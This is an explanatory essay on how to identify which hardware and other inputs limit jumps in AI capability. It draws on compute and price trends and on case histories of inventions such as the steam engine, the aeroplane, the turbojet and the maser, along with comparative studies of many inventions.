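# Which hardware and component inputs limit jumps in AI capability, and how to identify them from the history of technology

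## What it means for a part or machine to hold AI back

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or writing a program. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. A computer tunes these settings by running through examples, a process called training. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the machines available to researchers limit what they can try. For decades, researchers had little say in what those machines were. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how the field came to treat hardware as fixed and work around it.

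AI has often moved ahead when it adopted borrowed components, parts that demand in another market made cheap before AI or robotics took them over. The graphics card is the best-known example. Such stories are easy to tell afterwards, but it is harder to show that lack of the part was holding AI back, and harder still to say which part is holding it back now.

### Jumps, inputs and gates

A capability jump is a clear rise, within a short time, in what AI systems can do, though "clear" and "short" are matters of judgement. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a stricter notion, the discontinuity, in which some measure of progress lands well above the past trend. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to reach the same level. By that standard, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five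 years in 2007. The looser notion is more useful for questions about hardware, because a capability that rises exactly along a steep trend can still let people do something new.

An input is anything an AI advance needs, such as chips, memory, electricity, sensors, data, algorithms or money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three for the most advanced systems: computing resources, algorithmic advances and data. Those are enough for a chatbot in a data centre, but a robot also needs motors, batteries and cameras.

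A gating input is the necessary input that arrives last, so its arrival sets the earliest date of the advance. Hooker borrows the opening of *Anna Karenina* to argue that a project needs many things to go right and fails if any one of them is absent. Every successful invention therefore depended on many inputs, but most were already available and only the last to arrive delayed it. Identifying the gating input requires knowing when each input became available.

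### Missing, too expensive, or unused

"The hardware wasn't there yet" can describe three quite different situations.

The input may not exist. Nobody could build an aeroplane before there was an internal combustion engine, however good the wings.

An input may exist but cost too much. In the late 1980s and 1990s, engineers built several chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker calls some of them promising, but each revision needed custom silicon, which was expensive without a consumer market to spread the cost.

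An input may also be affordable before anyone has thought to use it. Bengio and colleagues mention that language models became sharply better at adding large numbers, without any new hardware, once people prompted them to work step by step. When the hardware for a capability already exists and only better software is missing, people usually call this a hardware overhang. Graphics chips, too, were on sale well before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people take as the start of modern AI.

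These situations call for different remedies (an invention, a lower price or a bigger budget, an idea), and some remedies can be predicted further ahead than others. A forecaster can extrapolate from a price that has fallen steadily for twenty years, but has much less to go on when the remedy is an idea nobody has had yet.

This division roughly follows Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, which measures how long people "waited" for an invention from the point when it was technically possible and had buyers at a price someone could charge. A wait of many years is normal even for recent inventions, because somebody has to get the idea, find the time and work through the failures. Under the essay's standard, an invention is possible only once it works well enough for practical use. Early light bulbs burned out too quickly and early computing machines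 were too slow. By the same standard, a part can exist as a laboratory sample and still not be available at the quality the job needs.

One reader of the essay objected that social and cultural reasons can explain away any delay, which makes the model hard to refute. This objection is fair and applies to AI too. If a jump in capability came late, someone can always say that nobody had thought of it sooner. Testing that explanation requires evidence beyond the historical account, such as a trial of the later software on the earlier machine.

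### Why a scarce input need not be the gate

The input that most limits AI is the one that would raise AI capability the most if it were loosened while the others stayed fixed. It may not be the scarcest or most expensive input. This test comes from development economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argues that reformers should go after the binding constraint, the one whose easing brings the largest gain, even if it is not the largest distortion in the economy. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but abolishing the tax may do almost nothing because firms there see little worth investing in.

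Memory chips in 2026 show how far scarcity and gating can come apart. In the third quarter worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, reached nearly $200 billion, up 369% in a year, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Shipments rose by only about 4%, so buyers were paying roughly four and a half times as much for each unit. Chipmakers had moved production towards high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs* gives a forecast by the research firm Gartner of who would go without: shipments of personal computers would fall by 10.4% in 2026 and of smartphones by 8.4%. The shortage was general, but it bit hardest on makers of cheap phones, who could not outbid a data centre. (AI companies may also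 have bought less memory than they wanted. A price cannot settle that.)

Developers can get around a scarce input with a larger budget or with a better algorithm, which gets the same result from less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Anyone who wanted only to match GPT-2 but could not afford to in 2019 therefore did not have to wait for cheaper chips.

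The remaining way around a bottleneck is to substitute another input, but the evidence that this is possible is inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues note that whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how much the inputs need each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether more researchers can make up for less computing in AI research. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are only useful together, like left and right shoes, and above one when they replace each other fairly easily. Their estimate was 2.58 when they measured the total computing used for research. It fell to −0.10, effectively zero, when they instead counted near-frontier experiments, on the view that an experiment teaches little unless it approaches the size of the largest current models. Whether labs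 have a ready substitute for computing or none at all therefore depends on which measure is right, and the data, which cover four firms over a few years, are not enough to determine that.

Several inputs can limit AI at the same time if they are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Suppose a new model needs processors and high-bandwidth memory in fixed proportion, and a company is short of both. Adding only one of them would not help, so a test that increased one input at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was a limit. The limiting input can also change. Once the company has enough processors, memory or electricity can become the limit.

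### Counting computation and pricing it

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast they are performed. A small neural network that the University of Montreal published in 2010 took about 3.5 × 10^14 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects figures on AI development. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 operations, according to Bengio and colleagues.

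These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) either counted operations from a model's published design or multiplied the running time of the chips by their speed. The second method often meant guessing which chip was used and assuming that it did useful work 10% of the time. The paper counted only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

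A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers designed GPUs to draw images in video games. GPUs also suit neural networks, because training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and that work can be split into many small, independent calculations.

Price-performance is the computing speed, or the number of operations, that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Over that period price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, a rate that gives a tenfold gain in a little over eight years. A newer Epoch AI series, which weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it, shows faster growth, of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Both use the speed on the specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach. Price-performance also depends on the buyer.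 In late 2025 a dollar bought two and a half times as much speed on one of Google's own chips as on Nvidia's GB300, in part because Google pays close to the cost of production while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

### How long the wait is

A hypothetical laboratory wants to do a training run that costs 100 times its budget. The chips exist and the method is known, so price is the only obstacle. Price-performance improves tenfold every eight years, or about 1.33 times a year. If the budget stays flat, the laboratory must wait 16 years for the two tenfold improvements it needs.

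Now let the budget triple every year as well. The price of the run falls by a factor of 1.33 each year while the money grows by a factor of 3, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of about 4 a year. After t years a gap of 100 has become 100 / 4^t, and the run is affordable when that reaches 1. Solving for t gives about 3.3 years. In general, with ln for the natural logarithm:

waiting time = ln(cost gap) / ln(yearly price improvement × yearly budget growth)

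Measured rates can replace the invented ones. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at a factor of 3.5 a year.

| Price-performance, per year | Budget, per year | Wait when the run costs 100 times the budget |
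|---|---|---|
| × 1.33 | flat | 16 years |
| × 1.33 | × 3 | 3.3 years |
| no change | × 3 | 4.2 years |
| × 1.49 (Epoch AI) | flat | 11.5 years |
| × 1.49 (Epoch AI) | × 2.4 (Cottier and colleagues) | 3.6 years |
| × 1.49 (Epoch AI) | × 3.5 (Epoch AI) | 2.8 years |

In the third row, the budget triples every year and the laboratory gets its run in 4.2 years even if chips never improve. Better chips shorten that wait by less than a year. The date of an advance therefore depends on how much people will spend as well as on the part. Much of the growth in training compute since 2018 has come from spending. Epoch AI splits the yearly growth into more chips (1.69 times), longer runs (1.53 times) and faster chips (1.41 times). On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth.

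Spending growth can also stop. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion, and they warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow. In the example, if the budget triples for two years and then stays flat, the wait grows from 3.3 years to 8.4. Prices also fall unevenly, which matters over a three-year wait. In Epoch AI's newer series, price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

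Better algorithms belong in the formula too, as a third factor inside the second logarithm. At the average pace implied by the 700-fold figure, about 2.5 times a year, the laboratory with the tripling budget waits two years. An error in this factor alone can ruin a forecast. A well-known one from 2020 put human-level AI in the 2050s largely because it assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%, by the reckoning in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

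Waiting for a faster computer can finish a calculation sooner than starting it as soon as it is affordable. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer if speed per dollar doubles every 18 months. Any job that takes less than 26 months on today's machine should start today. A job that takes 41 months finishes about three months sooner if the astronomer waits a year and buys a faster machine. A late date can therefore reflect a sensible decision to wait, which makes it harder to identify the limiting input from dates alone.

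Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. Historians can reconstruct a single invention to establish the order in which its parts arrived, and comparing many inventions can show whether the cases that fit a neat story are typical. For graphics cards, and for the phone, drone and car parts that ended up in robots, researchers can ask whether developers were waiting for lower prices or for new ideas. Running new software on old machines tests directly for a hardware overhang. Statisticians can estimate how much past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms, while engineers can add up chips, memory and power to estimate what will run short next. The restrictions on selling advanced chips to China come closest to an experiment that removes one input. Old forecasts whose dates have passed show how well hardware trends predict the timing of AI progress.

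## Case histories of inventions that waited for a part

James Watt designed a better steam engine years before he could get a good cylinder for it. The piston had to fit closely, and no workshop he could find bored large cylinders accurately enough. His first engine had a tin cylinder, hammered to shape against a block of hard wood, and he stuffed the gaps around the piston with felt, paper and oiled rags. Then John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who had patented a way of boring cannon in 1774, built a mill that bored an accurate cylinder. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) dates the commercial steam engine from the use of this mill.

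Historians who argue from a single case usually describe someone with a sound design and a reason to build it, whose attempts disappoint for want of one thing until that thing arrives and success soon follows. This argument relies mostly on the order of events, so it is weaker if something else arrived at about the same time. Around the time Watt got the use of the boring mill, in 1775, he also gained a rich partner, Matthew Boulton, and Parliament extended his patent to 1800. The dates alone would not show whether his engine succeeded because of the mill or because of the money and the patent. The leaking cylinder is still good evidence, because Watt's improvised repairs show what was wrong with the engine.

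### Where inventors look for the obstacle

Rosenberg asked why engineers attack one problem before another. The wish to cut costs cannot explain their choice, because every firm wants to cut costs and any saving will do. He argued that engineers respond to technical imbalances, in which one part of a process gets ahead of the rest and much of the gain is wasted until the other parts catch up.

One of Rosenberg's main examples is high-speed steel, an alloy for cutting tools that stays hard when very hot. Frederick W. Taylor and his associates exhibited it in Paris in 1900, in a lathe that made heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of about 20. Existing lathes could not stand the strain or turn fast enough, so over the next decade manufacturers rebuilt the whole machine around the tool, with heavier beds, stronger feeds and gears that an operator changed by moving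 a lever. Some of these changes went well beyond what the new steel required, and Rosenberg notes that the size of an invention may have no relation to the size of the problem that prompted it.

The historian Thomas Hughes had a similar idea, the reverse salient, which is a component that lags while the system around it advances. The term comes from military maps, where it means a stretch of front that has fallen behind. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) illustrates the idea with the ship's compass. Iron hulls and electric motors surrounded the magnetic compass with stray magnetism. Guns also fired farther, so a small compass error made a shell miss by much more. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors, funded by the arms race, had developed the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

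Both accounts describe where engineers direct their effort, which is not quite the same as what holds a technology back. Rosenberg writes that firms attack what they regard as the most restrictive constraint. People who work with a machine every day are often good judges of its faults, but they can be wrong, and the obstacle may not be a machine at all. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities running 70 generating stations at ten different frequencies, while Chicago had one cheap, unified system. Hughes blamed a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that kept suppliers within old parish and county boundaries, and found nothing wrong with the British generators or engineers. London's industrial development suffered as a result, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020).

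Researchers can measure the lag instead of relying on engineers' judgement. In *Dynamics of Reverse Salience as Technological Performance Gap*, Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008) compared the performance of personal-computer games with that of processors and graphics chips, and found that the games continuously trailed the chips. Such a gap shows which component is behind, but not how much the whole system would gain if that component caught up.

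Interrupted supplies are another source of evidence. During the First World War, a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and the Germans perfected a way of fixing nitrogen. Early in the Second World War, Japan occupied the rubber-growing regions of south-east Asia, and the United States built a synthetic rubber industry. Both materials had looked necessary until shortages led people to develop substitutes. However, Rosenberg chose cases in which the search for a substitute succeeded, so they do not show how often such searches succeed.

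### Components, gates and the burden of proof

Funk argues in *Technology Change and the Rise of New Industries* that technologies whose cost and performance improve exponentially are more likely to start new industries, partly because a better component can make a larger system feasible. This is the most useful of the three ideas for a forecaster, who can see a steady trend in a component before the system exists. But the forecaster still has to work out from the system's design how good the component must be, and that estimate may be badly wrong if nobody has built the system.

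A printing press could cut the price of a book far more once cheap paper replaced parchment. *Two Kinds of Technology Change* describes books in Europe before the fourteenth century, when 150 pages took the skins of 12 sheep and the parchment cost far more than the writing. Suppose parchment made up 80 of every 100 coins a book cost, and copying the other 20. A press that made copying free would save a fifth of the price. If paper replaced the parchment at a cost of 5 coins, the book would cost 25 coins, and the same press would save four-fifths. European paper production got properly under way in the 1300s, and presses with movable type followed about a century later.

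Korean printers had paper and movable type before Gutenberg, but the invention did not spread. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at Roots of Progress, attributes this to the lack of a market. He sorts the things an invention may be waiting for into gates. It may need a scientific foundation, as antibiotics needed the germ theory, or a component, as the aeroplane needed an engine. It may need a material, such as cheap steel girders for the skyscraper, or a manufacturing technique, such as precision machining for gears and bearings. Finally, it needs a market at a price someone will pay.

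*Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, another of Crawford's essays, argues that anybody who says an invention could have come earlier must examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each one out as the cause of the delay. Crawford learned this after describing the bicycle's ancestor, the draisine, as a wooden machine with iron tyres that an ancient craftsman could have made. A reader, Nick Szabo, pointed out that it reportedly had brass bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction.

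Crawford uses the electronic computer as his model case for the opposite claim, that an invention could not have come earlier. People had a strong motive to build one, above all in wartime, and had already built slower machines. ENIAC, finished in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I because it used vacuum tubes instead of magnetic relays. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907.

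The argument is convincing, but the computer came 38 years after the tube it depended on. Crawford suggests that the computer may also have needed more reliable tubes, or that only an insight was missing after 1907. Someone who had identified the right component in 1907 would still have had almost no idea when to expect the computer.

### The aeroplane

The aeroplane is the usual example of an invention that waited for an engine, and a rough calculation shows how good the engine had to be. In level flight the wings hold up the weight and the engine overcomes the drag. Take a machine that weighs 700 lb with its pilot, close to the weight of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer, and suppose that its wings give seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag. The drag is then 100 lb. At 30 miles an hour, which is 44 feet per second:

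power = drag × speed = 100 × 44 = 4,400 foot-pounds per second = 8 horsepower

A propeller might waste a quarter of the engine's power, so the engine has to deliver nearly 11 horsepower. If the frame and pilot account for 500 lb of the total weight, the engine can weigh at most 200 lb, or roughly 20 lb per horsepower.

Petrol engines of the 1880s were far too heavy for powered flight. Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach's 1885 engine produced about half a horsepower and weighed about 130 lb. At that ratio, a ten-horsepower engine would have weighed more than a ton. Carmakers then paid for many years of improvement, and in 1903 the Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, got about 12 horsepower from an engine weighing about 180 lb.

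A steam engine light enough for flights as short as the Wrights' first ones existed by the early 1890s. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam-powered machine hopped about 50 metres in France. Four years later, in England, Hiram Maxim tested an enormous steam-powered machine that lifted off its track. Its engines produced some 360 horsepower and weighed less than 10 lb per horsepower, including the boiler. Steam engines used too much water and fuel for long flights, but the Wrights' longest flight on their first day lasted only 59 seconds. Neither Ader nor Maxim had a way to control a machine in the air.

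Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, thought that the main difficulty in flight was power. His unmanned steam models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and he set out to build a larger version that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly spent years on the engine, which produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 lb. That was around 4 lb per horsepower, nearly four times better than the Wrights' engine. Langley's team launched the machine from a houseboat on the Potomac in October and December 1903, with Manly, who had never flown, on board. It fell into the river both times. Langley blamed the launching gear, and later engineers have often blamed a weak frame, but the engine was not the problem.

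Wilbur Wright had made the opposite judgement in a lecture to engineers in Chicago in 1901. He divided the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering, and said that only balance and steering remained a serious obstacle. The brothers could work on these with gliders, which need no engine. They twisted the wing tips to roll the machine, and in 1902 they added a movable rudder and made hundreds of controlled glides. They looked for an engine only after that. No manufacturer offered a suitable one, so Taylor built one in their bicycle shop in about six weeks. They made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash.

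Control was therefore the last necessary input to arrive, in the autumn of 1902. The engine had set an earlier limit, but a bicycle mechanic could easily supply one, which shows that the limit had already passed. Control needed no new part, only wood, cloth, wire and a great deal of practice. George Cayley had sent a man up in a glider in 1853, so people could have worked on control for decades before there was a usable engine. If they had, the engine would have been the last input to arrive. But few people had much reason to master steering while powered flight looked hopeless, and better engines may have encouraged them to try. In that case the engine influenced the date of powered flight even though it did not arrive last.

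### The turbojet and the maser

The component argument is stronger for the turbojet. In this engine, a compressor squeezes air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out the back. The turbine has to drive the compressor, and only the energy left over can push the aircraft. John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, but for more than a century afterward, driving the compressor left almost no energy for anything else.

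Suppose that a perfect turbine would extract 200 units of energy from the gas and that a perfect compressor would need 100. Real machines fall short of both:

energy left over = 200 × turbine efficiency − 100 / compressor efficiency

If the turbine and compressor are both 70% efficient, the turbine delivers 140 units of work and the compressor takes 143, so the engine cannot keep itself running. If both are 80% efficient, 35 units are left over. A modest improvement in each component makes a useless engine promising, with no change in the underlying idea.

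Hotter gas also helps, because the turbine can extract more energy from it. If heat raises the 200 units to 240, an engine with 70% efficiencies has 25 units left over. Better alloys, which let turbine blades survive the heat, could therefore partly make up for a poor compressor. Various combinations of alloy and compressor would have worked, so neither was the single limiting part.

Frank Whittle applied for his British jet patent in 1930 and ran an engine in 1937. Hans von Ohain, working separately in Germany, ran one the same year, which suggests that something available to both men had recently become good enough. Money also mattered. Whittle let his patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the renewal fee and the Air Ministry would not pay it.

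By contrast, the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, combined knowledge and techniques that had existed for years. It works by stimulated emission, in which a passing wave of the right frequency makes a molecule release extra energy, strengthening the wave. Albert Einstein described the effect in 1917. Physicists were steering beams of molecules in the 1920s and had measured ammonia's response to microwaves by 1934. Charles Townes thought of combining these in 1951, and he and his colleagues had an ammonia maser running at Columbia University in 1954.

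Crawford's rule requires checking whether the parts were available before concluding that somebody could have built a maser in the 1930s. A maser needs a precise metal cavity, and its builders needed good microwave sources and detectors. Radar research made such equipment much better and far more common during the Second World War. The idea therefore came several years after the parts were available, not several decades. Even so, nobody could have predicted a maser in 1954 from trends in the quality of microwave equipment. Two senior physicists in Townes's own department urged him to give the project up.

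### Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars

In all these cases somebody had to make the missing part, but often another industry has already made it. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) describes how this happened with machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American gunmakers developed methods for making large numbers of identical parts, and these methods also suited other products. The Harper's Ferry armoury was forging parts in shaped dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers adopted die forging in 1856. Thomas Blanchard's lathe, designed to carve gunstocks, also shaped the wooden forms on which shoemakers work.

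Bicycles came next, at first from the same factories. Albert Pope made his first Columbia bicycle in 1878 in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's plant in Hartford, and the Coventry Sewing Machine Company had played a similar role in England a decade earlier. Ball bearings were more difficult to make because the balls had to be hard, perfectly round and all the same size, and only grinding machines could achieve that.

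Bicycle makers borrowed two tools from other industries to make wheel hubs, according to Rosenberg's 1969 paper. Early in the 1890s, during the bicycle craze, they began to shape the outside of the hub with a forming tool, which other firms had used on soft metals to make items such as the caps of salt and pepper boxes. It worked so fast that drilling the inside became the slow step. To speed up the drilling, they adopted the oil-tube drill, which gunmakers already used on barrels. The drill carries oil to the cutting edge to cool it and clear away the chips.

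By 1905 many bicycle firms had turned to making cars, and the car industry soon bought 25 to 30% of machine tool output. Rosenberg used the term technological convergence for the way industries with quite different products face the same production problems, so that a solution one industry has paid to develop is available to the rest. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, applies the idea to computing and communications.

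This is the precedent for AI's borrowed components. The bicycle makers won what Hooker calls a hardware lottery, because gunmakers had already paid for a drill that happened to suit a hub. They still had to adapt what they borrowed, and the forming tool had to cut much harder metal than before. Gun factories had the drill before the 1890s, but bicycle factories adopted it because of a sudden demand for bicycles and a faster tool for the other side of the hub. The date that matters for a borrowed part is when it becomes good and cheap enough for the new job, which may be long after its invention.

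### Hindsight, thresholds and forgotten failures

Rosenberg concedes that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". One problem is that historians know the outcome. After 1903 it was obvious that control was the hard part of flight, but in 1901 Langley and Wilbur Wright, both well informed, disagreed about it. Expert committees can also be wrong. In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that gas turbines would be too heavy for aeroplanes, although a German jet had flown in secret ten months earlier. The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before the result was known, including those who were wrong.

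The answer also depends on what counts as success. Control arrived last for a flight of less than a minute, but to carry a passenger the Wrights also needed more power, and their 1908 machine had an engine of about 30 horsepower. A historian can therefore name either control or the engine as the gate, depending on the threshold. German jet engines flew in combat in 1944, but many lasted no more than about 25 hours, partly because Germany was short of the metals for heat-resistant alloys. The alloys needed for a working jet had arrived by the late 1930s, but those needed for an engine that lasted hundreds of hours had still not arrived in Germany by the end of the war. Crawford's test of practical use is reasonable for economic history, but it moves the date later and adds reliability and price as possible gates.

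The most serious gap in the record is the projects that had the part and still failed. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, notes that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates, and most of those firms left little trace. Langley's failure is famous because he was a public figure spending public money. If it were missing from the record, the claim that the airplane was waiting for an engine would look much stronger than it is. Failures from before the part arrived matter too. Crawford, in The Roots of Progress, could not settle whether unreliable vacuum tubes had delayed the computer, because he knew of no one who had tried to build an electronic computer with the earlier tubes and failed. A larger sample, such as Brian Potter's survey of 190 inventions, can show whether waiting for a part is typical, but it still leaves out attempts that never produced an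 invention.

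## Studies that compare many inventions

In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, examined how much earlier somebody could have built each of 190 inventions. Working that out by hand would take a historian years, so he used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic. The estimates assumed a skilled team with five years to build each invention. For 166 of the inventions, the model gave an "earliest plausible" date, when such a team might just have managed, and a later "earliest straightforward" date, when the team could have expected to succeed.

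Most of the inventions were not very late. The plausible date fell within 50 years of the real one for 64% of them, and the straightforward date did so for 90%. Of the inventions made after 1900, 75% had a straightforward date within ten years of the real one. A missing technology, such as a material or a machine, was the obstacle far more often than missing science.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, found this reassuring, since it suggests that people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible. But the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom fairly late. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a roll of paper, so it probably didn't depend on any new component.

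The results are more reassuring if one uses the straightforward date. Only about 17 of the 166 inventions came more than 50 years after it, while about 60 came more than 50 years after the plausible date. The straightforward date is probably better for forecasting, because few real inventors have a skilled team and five years of funding. The imaginary team also starts with its goal already chosen, so the results are much better evidence about missing parts than about missing ideas or money.

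### Accurate facts and the wrong bottleneck

Potter checked the answers for 20 inventions and found that about 97% of the claims he could verify were accurate. At that rate, if an answer rests on 20 claims and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Most errors would be harmless, but a wrong date for the part that decided the invention's timing would make the answer wrong. Potter also published the prompt and the full output for every invention, so anyone can look for mistakes.

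A study's conclusion can also be wrong even if every claim is right, because historians can look up when a certain kind of engine first ran but not whether a team without it would have failed. For the aeroplane, Tabarrok dates a sufficiently light and powerful engine to about 1880 and concludes that the late 1880s were the earliest feasible date. A historian who believes that flight was held back by the lack of a way to control the aircraft could accept any date for the engine and still reject that conclusion.

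The model was also trained on histories that record when each invention appeared and the usual explanation for it, so it may have repeated that explanation instead of testing it. Asking a second model would be only a limited check, since that model would have been trained on much the same histories.

### Several inventors at once

If nobody makes a thing for centuries, and then several people who have never heard of one another make it within a few years, they have probably all gained access to a new input. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about bottlenecks. According to The Technium's *Simultaneous Invention*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922, including calculus, the theory of evolution and the discovery of oxygen. The sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961, and pointed out that scholars had been rediscovering the phenomenon since at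 least the early nineteenth century.

Lists like these show that parallel invention happens, but not how often, because nobody compiled them from a full population of ideas. Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and tentatively estimates a 2–3% rate of simultaneous discovery in science and an 8% chance that someone reinvents a given invention within the next decade. Patent disputes suggest a much lower rate, around 0.02% a year.

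The rate is far higher among famous inventions. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. Potter found parallel efforts for 105 (55%) and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). The overall rate changed little over the period and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Potter suspects that his figures exceed Clancy's because important problems attract more people.

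Not all of the 105 cases suggest that an input had just become available. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time would almost certainly have kept it from working. Suitable materials came about two decades later, and Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948. Stainless steel is closer to the pattern a forecaster wants, because seven men in four countries discovered it without knowing of one another.

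Failed attempts can be more informative than simultaneous inventions. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, which shows that people already had the idea and wanted the machine, so something else was missing. By contrast, two inventors who succeed in the same year may both have thought of the idea only the year before.

Parallel inventors also do not always work independently. Thomas Hancock worked out how to vulcanise rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter tried to exclude copies of this kind but usually relied on existing histories to judge whether two efforts were independent.

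Even a clean cluster of inventions shows only when something changed, not what changed. The change may have been in demand. Many people worked on safety lamps because miners' lamps were causing fires, and many chemists looked for a smokeless gunpowder because armies disliked the smoke. A war could produce a cluster of inventions without any new component. Finding out what changed requires going back to the individual cases to see what the inventors had in common.

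### Measuring which part lags

Dedehayir and Mäkinen measured how far PC games trailed the hardware they ran on. They compared the speeds of Intel and AMD processors with the minimum speeds listed for over a thousand games, then did the same for the memory on graphics cards. The processor gap widened from 1996 to 2003, reaching up to 2,300 megahertz, and then narrowed until 2006. The gap in graphics memory grew throughout.

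Dedehayir and Mäkinen suggest that publishers made games that didn't need the best hardware so that people with older machines could buy them. Chipmakers meanwhile kept improving their products, perhaps for reasons unrelated to games. Dedehayir and Mäkinen concede that their study may be too narrow to identify causes.

Part of the growing graphics gap may come from measuring it by subtraction, because graphics memory usually goes up by doubling. If cards offer 16, then 32, then 64 megabytes, and games always require half of that, the gap grows from 8 to 16 to 32 megabytes, although the games are never more than one doubling behind. One remedy is to measure the lag in years as well, as Dedehayir and Makinen (2008) do in a companion paper. Another is to use the ratio of memory offered to memory required, which stays at 2 in this example. Daim, Justice and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying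 and forecasting the reverse salient in video game consoles*, use the ratio to forecast the largest gap among a console's processor, graphics chip and memory bandwidth.

None of these measures tests whether a lagging part delays anything. That requires comparing cases where the other parts were ready with cases where they were not. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) makes this comparison for lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Ten new generations reached the market between 1972 and 2009. Each was better than the generation it challenged, and customers knew about it and wanted better machines. Yet some generations took over quickly, some slowly and some not at all. Ignorance and weak demand cannot explain the difference, so this comparison is much cleaner than most.

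Adner and Kapoor's explanation starts from the difference between a technology's performance in development and its performance in use. An electric car with an excellent battery can still be inconvenient if there are few places to charge it. Similarly, a chipmaker gets little benefit from a new lithography machine unless a suitable mask to carry the pattern and a suitable light-sensitive coating for the silicon are ready.

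The old technology can improve in the meantime, often because the parts and materials used with it improve. Adner and Kapoor therefore expected the quickest takeovers where the new machine's complements were ready and the old machine had little room to improve, and the slowest where the new machine still lacked complements and the old one was still getting better. In the ten episodes, the time from a generation's first sale to its dominance of the market fitted this prediction well.

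A historian who dates a technology by its first sale could miss this kind of gate, because the missing part belongs to someone else's product. The old technology also affects the date, even though it is not an input to the new one, which makes it harder to forecast from a list of components. The evidence is thin. The study covers ten episodes, with only two or three for each of four combinations of conditions, and all come from one industry with a few expert customers. It also explains how fast a technology spreads once it is on sale, and other factors may determine when someone invents it.

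### Datasets and algorithms

In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, made this kind of comparison for AI. He took some of the most publicised advances of the previous 30 years and looked up when the key algorithm and the key dataset behind each had become available. *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Quanto, 2016) reports that the advances came, on average, about 18 years after the algorithm and less than 3 years after the dataset. Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of good training data had held up many breakthroughs.

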